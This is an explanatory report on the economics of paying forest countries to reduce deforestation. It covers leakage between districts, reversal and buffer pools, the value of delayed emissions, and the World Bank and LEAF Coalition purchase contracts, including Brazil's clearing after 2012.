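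### Central or local governments

A payer may also be able to choose between one contract with a national government and separate contracts with its regions. The usual advice is to contract with the national government, but Harstad and Mideksa's model supports this only where governments control their forests and profit from clearing them.

Each district in the model decides how much forest to protect, and the rest gets cut. Its payoff is:

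b × price × forest cut + (v − c × price) × forest protected

Here b is the weight the district gives to profits from cutting, v is the value of a unit of standing forest, and c reflects the cost of enforcement. Protection costs more when the price is high, because illegal loggers then have more to gain and the district needs more guards to deter them. The price falls as total cutting rises.

Property rights are strong if b is large and c is small. In that case, when one district conserves, the price rises and its neighbours earn more from their own cutting. A central government takes this gain into account, so it conserves more than separate districts would. When property rights are weak, the higher price mainly brings more illegal loggers to the neighbours' forests. A central government takes this into account, so it conserves less than separate districts would.

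Suppose the model also includes a payer who loses h for each unit of forest cut. If there is one central government, the payer offers it h per unit, which produces the highest total payoff. If there are n separate districts, the payer's best offer falls to 2h/(n + 1) per unit, which is half of h for three districts and a fifth for nine. Paying one district makes the others want to cut more, so the payer has to compensate them more as well.

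Weak property rights can reverse the payer's preference. A contract with one district sends loggers to its neighbours, who would then be worse off if they refused their own contracts, so they accept less money. Let g measure how much a district gains when the others cut less, with a negative value for a loss. The payer prefers local contracts if:

g/h < −(n − 1) ÷ [2(n + 1)]

With three districts, the payer prefers local contracts below a threshold of −0.25. Between −0.5 and −0.25, it prefers them because they are cheaper, even though more forest gets cut. Below −0.5, they also save more forest. Local contracts always lower the combined payoff of payer and districts, so the districts lose whenever the payer gains.

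The model also covers a payer who can reach only some districts. Its solution implies that leakage is k/(k + 1) when k districts are left out, which is 50% for one district and 90% for nine. These rates are high partly because the districts left out can easily cut more in the model, whereas real districts may run short of roads, workers or suitable land.

Harstad and Mideksa offer only anecdotal support for the distinction between strong and weak property rights. Dividing Indonesia into more districts increased deforestation, as their model predicts for strong property rights. In Nepal, where enforcement was poor, deforestation fell by 14% after the government handed forests to local management. But in their own table, illegal logging accounts for 60% of Indonesia's timber production, so Indonesia is a doubtful example of strong property rights.

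Local contracts also depend on the central government staying passive, because a government that regulates its regions can undo whatever a payer offers them. Norway declined to contract with Madre de Dios, a region of Peru, and said it would deal only with the national government.

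## Forest that is cleared after it has been paid for

Reversal moves clearing to a later year, whereas leakage moves it to another place. Suppose a country would clear 10,000 square kilometres of forest every year, and a payment persuades its government to hold clearing to 6,000 for one year. If clearing then returns to 10,000, the country has 4,000 square kilometres more forest than it would have had, but this delays the forest running out by only about five months. If clearing jumps to 14,000 the next year, the extra forest lasts a single year. The carbon stays in the trees for good only if some later government stops the clearing while that forest is still standing.

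### Brazil after 2012

Landholders cleared 4,571 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon in 2012, the lowest on record until 2026, according to Superinteressante's *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível* (2026). By the end of 2014, Norway had sent nearly all the money it had promised. Clearing then passed 10,000 square kilometres in 2019 and reached about 13,000 in 2021, almost three times the 2012 figure. That peak was still only half the rate of the early 2000s, as Ritchie (2026) points out in *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*.

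Whether the rise undid what Norway had paid for depends on the reference level. Norway's first payments used the 1996–2005 average of 19,632 square kilometres a year, so Brazil still counted as reducing deforestation in 2021. Between 2019 and 2022, however, Brazil cleared in total at least 12,400 square kilometres more than it would have at the 2006–2015 average of 8,141 a year. At the Amazon Fund's original rate of carbon per hectare, that is about 456 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the 315 million that all donors had paid for by the end of 2025. A generous reference level therefore also makes reversals harder to see.

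Brazil kept Norway's donations when clearing rose. The donations had paid for certified tonnes, and later clearing did not cancel the certificates, so Norway had a reason to stop paying but no claim to a refund. Brazil's own 2006 proposal would have carried years of high clearing forward as debits. The fund evidently did not do this, since a debit of 456 million tonnes would have more than offset the 41.6 million that the committee certified for 2024.

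### What a delay is worth

A delay has some value even if the forest eventually goes. Suppose a tonne emitted today does damage worth D, damage per tonne grows at a rate g each year, and the payer discounts future damage at a rate r. A tonne emitted T years from now does damage of D × (1 + g)^T, which is worth D × ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T today. Subtracting this from D and dividing by D gives the value of the delay as a share of a permanent tonne:

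value of delay = 1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^T

If damage grows at 2% a year (g) and the discount rate is 3% (r), storing a tonne for ten years is worth about 9% of storing it for ever. Storing it for fifty years is worth 39%, and for a century 62%. These values depend heavily on the gap between the two rates. If r is 5% and g stays at 2%, ten years of storage is worth 25%. If damage grows as fast as the discount rate, delaying the emission is worth nothing.

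At 9%, a payer who spends $5 on a tonne that lasts ten years pays the equivalent of $54 for a permanent one. That may still be a good purchase if a tonne does more than $54 of damage. Impermanence is therefore a reason to pay less for forest carbon, as Fearnside suggested in 2001, but not necessarily a reason to refuse it.

Groom and Venmans (2021), two economists, value temporary offsets in the same way but add terms for a late start, for failure and for the chance that the storage is not additional. For a store that is meant to last for ever but has a constant chance p of failing each year, their failure term reduces the value to:

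share of a permanent tonne = (r − g) ÷ (r − g + p)

If r − g is 1% and there is a 5% chance each year that a new government allows the forest to be cleared, a tonne stored under an open-ended promise is worth 17% as much as a tonne stored permanently, or about the same as a tonne stored with certainty for 19 years.

LSE's *The social value of offsets*, a summary of their later work, proposes that a seller store 2.5 tonnes for 50 years to make up for one tonne emitted. Each stored tonne therefore offsets 40% of an emitted tonne, close to the 39% from the simple formula. The University of Exeter's *Researchers calculate economic value of temporary carbon reduction* (2023) covers the reverse case, in which a company that emits a tonne now and commits to removing it permanently in 50 years would pay 33% of today's carbon price for the damage in between.

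Some critics reject this approach. They argue that if the goal is to limit warming by a certain date, storing carbon that returns to the air before then does little good. *Realizing the social value of impermanent carbon credits* describes this view but disagrees with it, and counts temporary storage as a benefit. The critics are right if only the temperature on the target date matters. But people also suffer from heat and lost harvests in the years before, and delaying emissions reduces that damage.

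The critics' case is stronger when a company uses forest credits to justify burning coal or oil, because carbon dioxide from fossil fuels affects the atmosphere for centuries or longer. In *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, Venmans, Rickels and Groom (2025) suggest using temporary storage to offset methane instead. Methane does much of its warming soon after release, so temporary storage can offset it more closely, and the amount of storage needed hardly depends on the discount rate.

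### How a buffer pool works

Most sellers of forest credits promise more than a delay, and they back the promise with a buffer pool, a reserve of unsold credits that the pool's manager cancels after a loss. The World Bank runs one for the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF), its fund for buying emission reductions from forest countries. Under FCPF's *Buffer Guidelines* (2026), the Bank first sets aside up to 15% of a country's verified tonnes for measurement error. It then scores the risk of reversal and withholds a share of the remainder:

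| Source of risk | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak support from local people and other groups | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Weak institutions or poor coordination | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Failure to address the causes of clearing | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Fire, storms and drought | 0% | 3% | 5% |

The total ranges from 10% to 40%. Take a country with 10 million verified tonnes, a measurement deduction of 8%, high institutional risk, medium risk for local support and for the causes of clearing, and low natural risk:

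- set aside for measurement error = 10 million × 8% = 0.80 million tonnes
- reversal rate = 10% + 10% + 5% + 3% = 28%
- paid into the pool = 9.2 million × 28% = 2.58 million tonnes
- left to sell = 6.62 million tonnes

Suppose the country sells all of these, and in the next period its emissions are 4 million tonnes above the reference level. The manager first cancels the country's own 2.58 million tonnes in the pool, and then the 0.80 million set aside for measurement error. The manager would cancel any unsold tonnes next, but the country has none, so the last 0.62 million come from other countries' contributions.

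The country must replace all 4 million from later results. If the loss came before the third year and was no larger than half the country's contribution to the pool, it can start selling some of its new tonnes once it has replaced half of what it owes. Otherwise it can sell nothing until it has replaced everything. This protects the other countries, but a government that owed many tonnes would have to restrain clearing for years before it earned any money.

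If the whole pool is too small to cover a loss, the sales contract determines what happens. Under FCPF's general contract terms, the seller is in default if it hasn't compensated for a reversal within 90 days of the Bank's finding. These duties end with the contract. A year before then, the country should have its own equivalent pool, with outside checks until the end of 2040. If it has none, the manager cancels the country's remaining buffer credits, leaving no reserve for later losses.

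ART TREES also uses a buffer pool, and its risk assessment has included an automatic 10% deduction for countries whose forest emissions vary little from year to year. ICVCM (2026), a body that sets quality rules for carbon credits, called for ending that deduction for countries that have kept most of their forest. It also wants those countries to monitor and compensate for reversals for 20 years from the start of crediting. Past stability is weak evidence of future safety. Clearing in Brazil was fairly stable under the two presidents after Lula's first period in office, then rose sharply.

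A pool also offers less protection if countries can leave early. Schneider and colleagues noted that the draft of the latest ART TREES rules set no minimum period of participation, except for credits sold to airlines, where the minimum was 20 years. By contrast, the UN's new carbon market under the Paris Agreement bases contributions on the risk of reversal over 100 years, according to the UNFCCC.

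### Are the reserves large enough?

The World Bank's FCPF (2024) acknowledged that some programmes had underestimated their risk and then suffered larger reversals than expected. It made the scoring rules more detailed but left the percentages unchanged. Under the new rules, a country's institutions count as low-risk if they average at least eight years' experience of relevant programmes in the past ten. Brazil's plan to control Amazon deforestation dated from 2004, so the country would probably have passed that test in 2018, before Bolsonaro's government abolished the plan.

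Even the highest withholding rate, 40%, would not have covered Brazil's excess clearing. To sell 315 million tonnes, Brazil would have put 210 million into the pool, less than half of the 456 million calculated above. Brazil could have covered the rest only because the committee had certified billions of tonnes that no donor had bought.

The most thorough test of a buffer pool comes from California, which lets polluters offset some of their emissions with credits from forests across the United States. The state guarantees that the carbon will stay stored for 100 years. Projects contribute between 8.7% and 19.2% of their credits to the pool, including 2% to 4% to cover wildfire. *California’s forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, a study led by the research group CarbonPlan, compared those contributions with the losses so far.

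By January 2022 projects had contributed 31 million credits to the reserve, about 6 million of them to cover fire losses. The researchers overlaid maps of the projects and of recent fires, and found six projects with significant damage. The state had already cancelled 1.1 million credits for two of them. For the other four, the researchers estimated losses from satellite maps of dead trees or, where no such map existed, from similar fires nearby. In less than ten years, estimated losses across the six projects had reached between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits, or 95% to 114% of the fire credits that were meant to last a century.

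This did not empty the pool, because the manager can use any credit to cover any loss, and fire had taken only about a fifth of the total. But the other reserves can make up the difference only if they are larger than necessary, and the researchers doubt that they are. Covering losses from a single tree disease, sudden oak death, could take 82% to 159% of the credits set aside for all diseases and insects, though that range comes from scenarios, whereas the fires had already happened. The study also found no published analysis supporting the percentages, and California applies the same fire ratings to forests in rainy upstate New York as to those in the dry West.

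Later filings suggest that the fire estimate was too low. The study had estimated that three of the burnt projects lost 4.3 to 5.5 million tonnes in total. One of the three, the Colville project, has since reported losses of more than 5.5 million tonnes alone, according to CarbonPlan (2023). Together with the credits cancelled earlier, that exceeds the entire fire reserve as it stood in 2022. Badgley (2023) reported in *Another buffer pool update*, also from CarbonPlan, that a second burnt project would leave the programme and a third might follow.

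California's pool at least spreads its risk over more than a hundred projects. A pool of countries has far fewer members, and an election in one of them can cause a larger loss than any fire.

### What can bind a government

The World Bank can cancel buffer credits without the seller's consent because it controls the accounts. The other remedies depend more on cooperation from the government that let the forest be cleared.

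Reducing future credits, as the World Bank does after a reversal, works only if the government wants to sell again. Bolsonaro's government had abolished the committee that certified the tonnes, so a debit would have cost it nothing while it was in office.

A duty to repay would be hard to enforce, because the payer would have to collect from a state that may deny owing anything, and often from a government that never received the money. Under the World Bank's terms, if a disaster or similar event ends a contract, the Bank may reclaim advances that the seller has not yet earned, but it must still pay for tonnes already delivered. Bankruptcy can also end a private landowner's duties under California's programme. A refund is much easier to secure if the payer keeps part of the price in an account abroad until the risk has passed.

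Insurance moves the loss to a third party. *Evolving permanence approach to mitigate carbon offset reversal risk* (Wu, 2026) describes buffer pools as the traditional cover, but a buyer could instead pay a company to replace lost credits or refund their price. This would protect the buyer even if the state refused to cooperate, but it would not bind the state any more than before. The insurer would also have to price the chance that a government causes the loss deliberately.

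With annual rent, the payer has no money to recover if the forest is cleared, because it pays only for each year that the carbon remains there. With g at 2% and r at 3%, storing a tonne for a year is worth about 1% as much as storing it permanently, or 5 cents if permanent storage is worth $5. Renting the 315 million tonnes that donors bought from Brazil would cost about $15 million in the first year, compared with nearly $1.6 billion to buy them. A $15 million payment would hardly influence Brazil's policy, so the payer would have to value permanent storage at much more than $5 a tonne for rent to affect it.

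Rent gives each new government something to lose by clearing the forest, although it does not bind the government either. The payer must also keep paying for as long as it wants the forest to stand. Venmans and colleagues think monitoring periods of 20 to 30 years are easier to enforce than longer ones, but even 20 years is five presidential terms in Brazil. The forest country also bears a risk, because a donor's parliament can end the payments in any annual budget.

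## What is paid and what clearing the forest would earn

At the Amazon Fund's original rate of 367 tonnes per hectare, Norway's price of $5 a tonne comes to $1,835 for a hectare that nobody clears. The donor pays this once, but a ranch or plantation on the same hectare would earn money every year. Comparing the two requires a discount rate, the percentage by which money loses value for each year its owner has to wait. At a discount rate of r, a profit of A dollars a year for ever has a net present value of A ÷ r dollars. This table gives the yearly profit per hectare that each carbon price just matches:

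| Discount rate | At $5 a tonne | At $10 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $37 | $73 |
| 5% | $92 | $184 |
| 10% | $184 | $367 |

A soy farmer who makes more than $184 a hectare after costs would therefore turn down $5 a tonne at any of these rates. Someone who might lose the land next year probably discounts future profits heavily and would accept less.

### Cattle and oil palm

Ranching is the main competing use of forest land in the Brazilian Amazon, where pasture covers 85% of the cleared land still in use. *Carbon prices, forest conservation and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Assunção, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) values the region's future cattle output without carbon payments at $376 billion, at a 2% discount rate. Farms covered about 62 million hectares in 2021, and in the model they spread to roughly 84 million. Dividing the total by those areas gives $4,500 to $6,000 per hectare,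 or very roughly $90 to $120 of cattle per hectare a year.

Those figures are sales, before the rancher pays for fences, workers and calves. At a 10% discount rate, $5 a tonne is worth more than everything the ranch sells. At 2%, it matches a profit of $37, or 30% to 40% of sales, so a well-run ranch might still earn more than the payment. *Projecting Global Land-Use Change and Its Effect on Ecosystem Service Provision* also found that farm returns in Brazil were so low that credits at $5 a tonne would prevent almost as many emissions as credits at $150, provided that the programme cost little to run.

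Oil palm is much harder to outbid. *REDD in the red* (Butler, Koh and Ghazoul, 2009) modelled 10,000 hectares of old-growth forest in Sumatra that a company could either plant with palms or keep for carbon credits. Over 30 years, palm oil was worth $3,835 to $9,630 per hectare, while credits sold to voluntary buyers were worth $614 to $994. The palm figures include some income from logging the site, which helps pay for planting. The main article doesn't state its discount rate, so these sums can't be compared directly with those for cattle.

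Keeping that forest would avoid 546 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare. If a buyer paid for all of it at once, $5 a tonne would bring in $2,730 per hectare, less than palm oil. A price of $10 would bring in $5,460, more than the low estimate for palm oil but not the high one. Credits sold gradually need a higher price. ITTO, an organisation of countries that trade in tropical timber, cites a break-even range of $18 to $46 from the same research. On peatland, which holds far more carbon, the break-even price is about two fifths of that.

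Crop prices can also change faster than a carbon contract. Palm oil rose from $478 a tonne in 2006 to $1,196 in the second quarter of 2008, so a carbon price that paid more than growing oil palm at the start of a contract could have been far too low two years later.

### The supply curve

Economists can rank threatened forests by the payment each owner would need per tonne of avoided emissions. The resulting supply curve shows how many tonnes a payer could buy at each price. It starts low, with remote forest that would become poor pasture, and rises steeply towards forest that would become good cropland.

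Early global estimates made forest carbon look cheap. *Predicting the deforestation-trend under different carbon-prices* (2006) estimated that halving emissions from deforestation would cost about $33 billion a year if payments went only to places where clearing was expected and payment would reduce it. The cost ranged from $3 billion to $200 billion depending on the policy's design. *Global cost estimates of reducing carbon emissions through avoided deforestation* (Kindermann, Obersteiner and colleagues, 2008) compared three economic models. It estimated that reducing deforestation by 10% would cost up to $1.7 billion a year, while halving it would cost $17.2 billion to $28 billion, at least ten times as much for five times the reduction.

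More recent work finds higher costs. *The economic costs of planting, preserving, and managing the world's forests* (Austin, Baker and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which protecting one forest raises timber prices and changes logging elsewhere. It estimates that planting, forest management and avoided clearing together could provide 2.1 billion tonnes of reductions a year by 2035 for $16 billion a year, but that 4.6 billion tonnes would cost $116 billion. In the model, avoided deforestation alone supplied 0.3 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year at starting prices of $5 to $100 a tonne. Some later estimates, such as those in *Land‐based measures to mitigate climate change*, count reductions as "cost-effective" at up to $100 a tonne, twenty times what Norway paid.

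### What the state gives up

Curves like these mostly measure what landholders lose. A government that stops clearing also has to pay for police and courts, but the 2006 model explicitly left out the costs of monitoring and of preventing illegal logging. It also loses tax revenue, and people lose jobs in slaughterhouses, sawmills and trucking. A ranch's profits don't include these losses. Farmers who oppose the policy can vote against the government or persuade a state to undermine it, as Mato Grosso did when it withdrew tax incentives from companies in the soy moratorium.

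Illegal clearing fits the curve especially badly. Assunção and colleagues attribute most Amazon deforestation to illegal activity, largely land-grabbing on public land, which governments have at times tolerated and rewarded with amnesties. Someone who seizes public forest hopes to gain the land as well as the income from cattle. Paying that person to stop would reward the crime and attract others, so the state has to stop the clearing by enforcing the law. The cost of enforcement may have little to do with what a ranch earns.

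The state also benefits from keeping forest, which lowers the net cost of not clearing it. Climate Policy Initiative reports that deforestation reduced dry-season rainfall in the region by about 21 millimetres over 35 years, and farms and hydroelectric dams depend on that rain.

Instead of adding up these costs and benefits, Assunção and colleagues infer Brazil's valuation from its behaviour. They treat the country as a single planner and ask what value it must have placed on avoiding a tonne of emissions to clear as much forest as it did between 1995 and 2008. The answer is $6.80. In principle this figure reflects politics as well as profits, though only the politics of those years. The researchers then add a foreign payment for each tonne of net capture, meaning the carbon absorbed by regrowing forest minus emissions from clearing and farming. All amounts in this table are present values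 in billions of dollars:

| Payment per tonne | Cattle output | Output lost | Payments received |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 376 | – | 0 |
| $10 | 88 | 288 | 128 |
| $15 | 48 | 328 | 228 |
| $20 | 26 | 350 | 325 |
| $25 | 16 | 360 | 417 |

Only at $25 do the payments exceed the lost output. The model has Brazil accept $10 because the country also values the forest for its own sake, at $6.80 a tonne. The table overstates the loss, since it deducts no ranching costs, but a finance minister comparing cash with cash would probably want much more than $5. The model also assumes that clearing stops once the government decides it should. (Norway's forest initiative helped fund the research.)

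Under this contract, Brazil earns money only if it absorbs more carbon than it emits, whereas REDD+ pays for reduced clearing alone. At $25 a tonne, the region absorbs 17.8 billion tonnes over 30 years instead of emitting 14.7 billion. The buyer pays for only the 17.8 billion tonnes absorbed, so the total improvement of 32.5 billion tonnes works out to $13.70 a tonne. Brazil can earn so much from regrowth because people have already cleared a vast area. Climate Policy Initiative's *Carbon and the Fate of the Amazon* estimates that at $20 a tonne, letting forest regrow would pay better than cattle in nearly the whole region.

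### One price for every tonne

A payer who offers everyone the same price overpays for cheap reductions and gets none of the expensive ones. Suppose three districts can each avoid 10 million tonnes of emissions, at costs of $1, $4 and $12 a tonne. At $5 a tonne, the two cheaper districts join, and the payer spends $100 million on reductions that cost them $50 million. The third district, which has the good cropland, keeps clearing its forest.

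To bring in the last district, the payer has to offer every district $12 a tonne, which raises the bill to $360 million. The last 10 million tonnes add $260 million, or $26 a tonne, because the other districts also receive the higher price. Paying each district exactly its own cost would take $170 million, but the payer doesn't know those costs, and each district has a reason to exaggerate them.

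The overpayment can be very large. In every scenario that Austin and colleagues modelled for 2055, land managers' own costs were less than a quarter of what payers spent. In the most expensive scenario, payers spent $393 billion a year on reductions that cost land managers about $40 billion.

Norway's price probably had little influence on Brazil or Indonesia, since both came to have far more reductions to offer than it would buy.

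### When the buyer can wait

A rich country and a forest's owner may fail to agree on a price for conservation even if the country values the forest at more than the owner could earn by cutting it. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) explains why this can happen even with clear property rights and perfect information. Unlike someone who has to buy a car before driving it, the country already has what it wants until the owner starts cutting.

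In each period of Harstad's model, the buyer decides whether to buy the forest. If it doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut. The game ends when the buyer buys or the owner cuts. Suppose cutting earns the owner $100, losing the forest costs the buyer $200, the price is $150, and both value a dollar next year at 95 cents today.

If the game lasted only one year, the buyer would pay, because otherwise the owner would cut. When the game can continue, this reasoning no longer holds. An owner who is sure of selling next year would rather wait than cut, since $150 next year is worth $142.50 today. But then the buyer has no reason to pay yet. If the buyer never pays, the owner cuts, and the buyer would have done better to pay at once.

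Neither can therefore follow a fixed plan, and in equilibrium both act at random. Let C be the value of cutting, P the price, E the buyer's loss and δ the value today of a dollar next year. If the buyer bears no cost of guarding the forest, the yearly probabilities are:

- probability of buying = C × (1 − δ) ÷ [δ × (P − C)] = 10.5%
- probability of cutting, if the buyer has not bought = P × (1 − δ) ÷ (E − δP) = 13.0%

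At these probabilities, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour. If the owner waits, it has a 10.5% chance of receiving $150 next year and can otherwise cut for $100. Waiting is therefore worth $105.26 next year, or $100 today, the same as cutting now. If the buyer waits, it has a 13% chance of losing $200 and can otherwise buy next year. The expected cost of waiting is $150, the same as buying now.

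In this example, there is a 53% chance that the owner eventually cuts the forest, although a sale would have left both sides better off. If the owner can cut the forest piece by piece, Harstad interprets the probabilities as the shares bought and cut each year.

A forest can be less likely to survive when it is worth more to the buyer. If the buyer's loss from cutting doubles to $400 and the two sides still split the gain from a sale equally, the price rises to $250 and the forest's chance of survival falls from 47% to 32%. Additional buyers can also make cutting more likely, because each hopes that another will pay.

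Annual REDD+ contracts are more like renting a forest than buying it. Harstad finds the same problem with renting, and because the buyer must decide whether to renew each time a contract ends, the risk of cutting never goes away. Renting can still be better than buying if the buyer would find it expensive to guard the forest, as a foreign government would.

The result depends on two assumptions that Harstad calls "strong and crucial". The price must exceed what cutting would earn, and the buyer must be able to stay away from negotiations. If the price in the example were below about $105, the owner would rather cut now than sell next year, so the buyer would buy immediately. If the buyer had to negotiate, the buyer and owner would also agree immediately.

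Harstad also rules out strategies that depend on the date. Otherwise an owner could threaten to cut on fixed dates unless paid, and the buyer would pay straight away. He excludes such threats because both sides would want to renegotiate once a date had passed. The model also leaves out reputation. Its owner controls all the cutting, whereas Brazil's government has to restrain thousands of ranchers and land-grabbers.

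### Payment as a reward for threats

In this model, the buyer pays because the owner might cut the forest, so an owner can gain by making cutting more attractive. Suppose a government builds a road that raises the value of cutting from $100 to $120. If the price stays at $150, the yearly chance of a sale doubles to 21%. The owner's expected payoff at the start rises from $105 to $126, slightly more than the $20 increase in the value of cutting. Harstad's other examples of such investments are logging capacity and trade deals that open new markets for timber.

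The owner has no comparable reason to make conservation more attractive. If the forest becomes more valuable to the buyer, the owner's expected payoff does not change. If the owner starts to value it too, for example because of tourism, the threat to cut weakens and the payoff falls.

Sometimes an owner has to carry out the threat. Harstad cites villagers in the Solomon Islands who agreed to protect dolphins for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

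The reference level determines which threats to clear forest earn money under REDD+. If the level is an average of past clearing, a new road or an announced plantation earns nothing unless clearing rises. If the level is adjusted for national circumstances, a government can earn credits for planned clearing that it does not carry out. The net-capture contract that Assunção and colleagues propose counts from zero, so a government cannot sell more tonnes by planning to clear forest. It could still seek a higher price per tonne by threatening to clear more.

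## Purchase contracts of the World Bank and the LEAF Coalition

Norway decided from year to year how many tonnes to buy from Brazil and Indonesia, so neither country could know what a further reduction would earn. In an emission reductions purchase agreement, the buyer and seller agree in advance on a price and a maximum number of tonnes, and the buyer pays once an independent auditor has confirmed the reductions. The World Bank has signed 15 of these agreements with forest countries. The LEAF Coalition, a group of governments and companies, has signed at least five, four of them with countries that also sell to the Bank.

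### From readiness grant to payment

The World Bank set up the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility in 2008 with two funds. The Readiness Fund, now closed, gave countries money and technical help to prepare before they had any emission reductions to sell. The Carbon Fund, which opened in 2011, pays for those reductions by the tonne. Climate Funds Update, which tracks public climate money, lists $1.04 billion in approved funding for the whole facility. The Carbon Fund's 15 purchase agreements account for $721 million of that, leaving about $314 million for readiness.

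The Carbon Fund chose 18 countries based on the programmes they proposed. Mexico, Peru and Nicaragua dropped out, and the other 15 had signed agreements by 2021. Each country sends the Bank a monitoring report with its emissions for the period, and an accredited auditor checks it. The Bank records the verified tonnes in its own registry and pays $5 for each tonne under contract.

Costa Rica has been through this process twice. It first received $16.4 million, according to a World Bank text on NL4WorldBank, and then another $17.6 million in the year to June 2025. At $5 a tonne, the two payments cover about 6.8 million tonnes. Another 5.1 million tonnes remained under the contract, which implies an original volume of about 12 million tonnes, worth $60 million.

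Costa Rica then asked to deliver only 500,000 of the remaining tonnes and to keep the other 4.6 million for sale elsewhere. The fund's donors agreed in June 2025, according to the *Forest Carbon Partnership Facility Carbon Fund Annual Review 2024-2025* by the British energy department (DESNZ), one of those donors. At $10 a tonne, the lowest price in LEAF's published contracts, the 4.6 million tonnes would bring in $46 million instead of $23 million under the fund's contract. A commercial buyer would probably not have let a seller out of a contract because the market price had doubled. The donors could agree to it because they want to get money to forest countries and have little use for the credits.

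Indonesia's payment took much longer. Its programme in East Kalimantan province achieved verified emission reductions of 26.2 million tonnes in the 2019–20 reporting period, and the contract covered 22 million of them. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *Indonesia Completes Delivery of Contracted Emission Reductions Under the FCPF* (2026) reports that the Bank advanced $20.9 million in November 2022 but did not send the other $89.1 million until December 2025. Officials who limited forest clearing in 2019 may well have left office before most of the money arrived.

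Mozambique's third report showed a negative result, after auditors had verified the first two. If auditors confirm this result, the Bank could cancel the 1.77 million tonnes of credits it issued for the previous period. The facility's buffer pool holds 22 million tonnes, so the loss would not endanger other countries' credits. Mozambique and the Bank have since reduced the volume in the contract.

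### Why so little of the money has moved

By November 2025 the facility's totals, as fundsforNGOs gives them, were well below what the donors had set out to buy:

| | Million tonnes | Value at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum under contract | 144 | $721 million |
| Reported by countries | 131 | – |
| Issued as credits | 63 | – |
| Paid for | 46.5 | $232 million |

The reported and issued tonnes include some that countries produced beyond their contracts. Indonesia's payment in December brought the total to about $320 million, still less than half the maximum.

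Auditing accounts for much of the gap. By June 2025, countries had submitted 22 monitoring reports, compared with the 31 the donors had expected, and auditors had verified 15, compared with an expected 27. DESNZ blames a shortage of qualified auditors, their inexperience with programmes of this size, and procedures that take longer than planned. Five of the 15 countries had submitted a report but had none verified.

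Some countries also produced fewer tonnes than they had promised. In October 2025 the Bank asked donors to approve a smaller contract for the Dominican Republic. Better data had lowered the estimate, and the original plan had allowed too little time to raise money, train staff and get ministries to work together. The readiness grants were supposed to cover this early work but evidently covered only part of it.

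The donors have therefore paid in far more than the countries have received. At the end of June 2025 the Carbon Fund held $663 million of the $875 million that donors had contributed, and $96 million was not committed to any contract. The donors have extended the fund twice, most recently to 2028. DESNZ expects more money to go unspent as countries follow Costa Rica and sell their emission reductions elsewhere.

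### LEAF's buyers and prices

The members of the LEAF (Lowering Emissions by Accelerating Forest finance) Coalition are the governments of Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea and more than 30 companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Landmark Forest Protection Funding in Nepal* (2026). The law firm represents Emergent, the nonprofit that coordinates the coalition. Emergent signs the contract with the forest government and resells the credits to members.

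In the LEAF Coalition's first two deals, at least ten companies and foundations, including Bayer, McKinsey and the Walmart Foundation, agreed to buy credits from Ghana or Costa Rica. Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States guaranteed the purchase of part of the volume in each deal, according to the coalition's *Costa Rica and Ghana agree landmark deals to supply forest carbon credits* (2024). The guarantee matters most if companies lose interest in forest credits between signing and delivery, which can be years apart.

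Ghana's contract set a price of $10 a tonne, twice the World Bank's. No LEAF contract with a published price and volume sets a lower price, so $10 has been the minimum in practice. Later contracts reached $15.

### How ART TREES turns a result into credits

At first, LEAF bought only credits certified under ART TREES. To sell to LEAF, a government needs a national climate target that includes forests, along with most of what the UN framework requires. The LEAF Coalition's *Convite à apresentação de propostas* (2022), the application form for governments, lets applicants that don't yet meet all the requirements submit a plan for meeting them. A state or province must also have a letter of authorisation from its national government.

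TREES calls the reference level a crediting level and bases it on emissions in an earlier reference period. Countries that have kept most of their forest can choose a different crediting level. The form asks for estimates for the five years from 2022 to 2026, and Ghana's first credits also cover five years, 2017 to 2021. For each year:

credits = crediting level − emissions − deductions for reversal, leakage, uncertainty and double counting

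The deduction for double counting covers tonnes that the seller has promised to another buyer. A related deduction covers tonnes the seller has no legal right to sell. For example, if private landowners or indigenous communities own the carbon in a third of the forest, the government cannot sell their share without an agreement with them.

An independent auditor then checks the result. In Ghana the audit also covered safeguards, governance, public participation and the plan for sharing the money. The UN rules do not provide for such an audit. According to LEAF Coalition's *Indigenous Peoples and Local Communities in LEAF*, LEAF's contracts add a sanction by letting the buyer withdraw if a government breaches the Cancún safeguards or anti-corruption law.

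After the audit, ART issues credits with serial numbers on a public registry. ART is separate from both LEAF and Emergent, so the buyers do not certify the credits they buy.

### Five contracts and two deliveries

According to LEAF Coalition's *Forest Governments*, 27 national and regional governments had submitted eligible proposals to LEAF by April 2025, and ten had signed letters of intent, but only three had signed purchase agreements. Two more have signed purchase agreements since. The figures for Ghana and Costa Rica come from MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site; those for the Brazilian state of Pará from Mongabay's *World's largest carbon credit deal under fire as Amazon prosecutors seek repeal* (2025); those for Côte d'Ivoire from Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Landmark Forest Protection Funding in Africa* (2025); and those for Nepal from UN-REDD's *Turning point jurisdictional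 REDD Nepal* (2026).

| Seller | Signed | Maximum value | Maximum tonnes | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | December 2023 | $50 million | 5 million | $10 |
| Costa Rica | December 2023 | $14 million | – | – |
| Pará | September 2024 | $180 million | 12 million | $15 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | November 2025 | $23 million | – | – |
| Nepal | January 2026 | $55 million | 4 million | $13.75 |

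The maximum values total $322 million, less than a third of the more than $1 billion that LEAF has secured, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Costa Rica becomes the first country in the world to access climate*.

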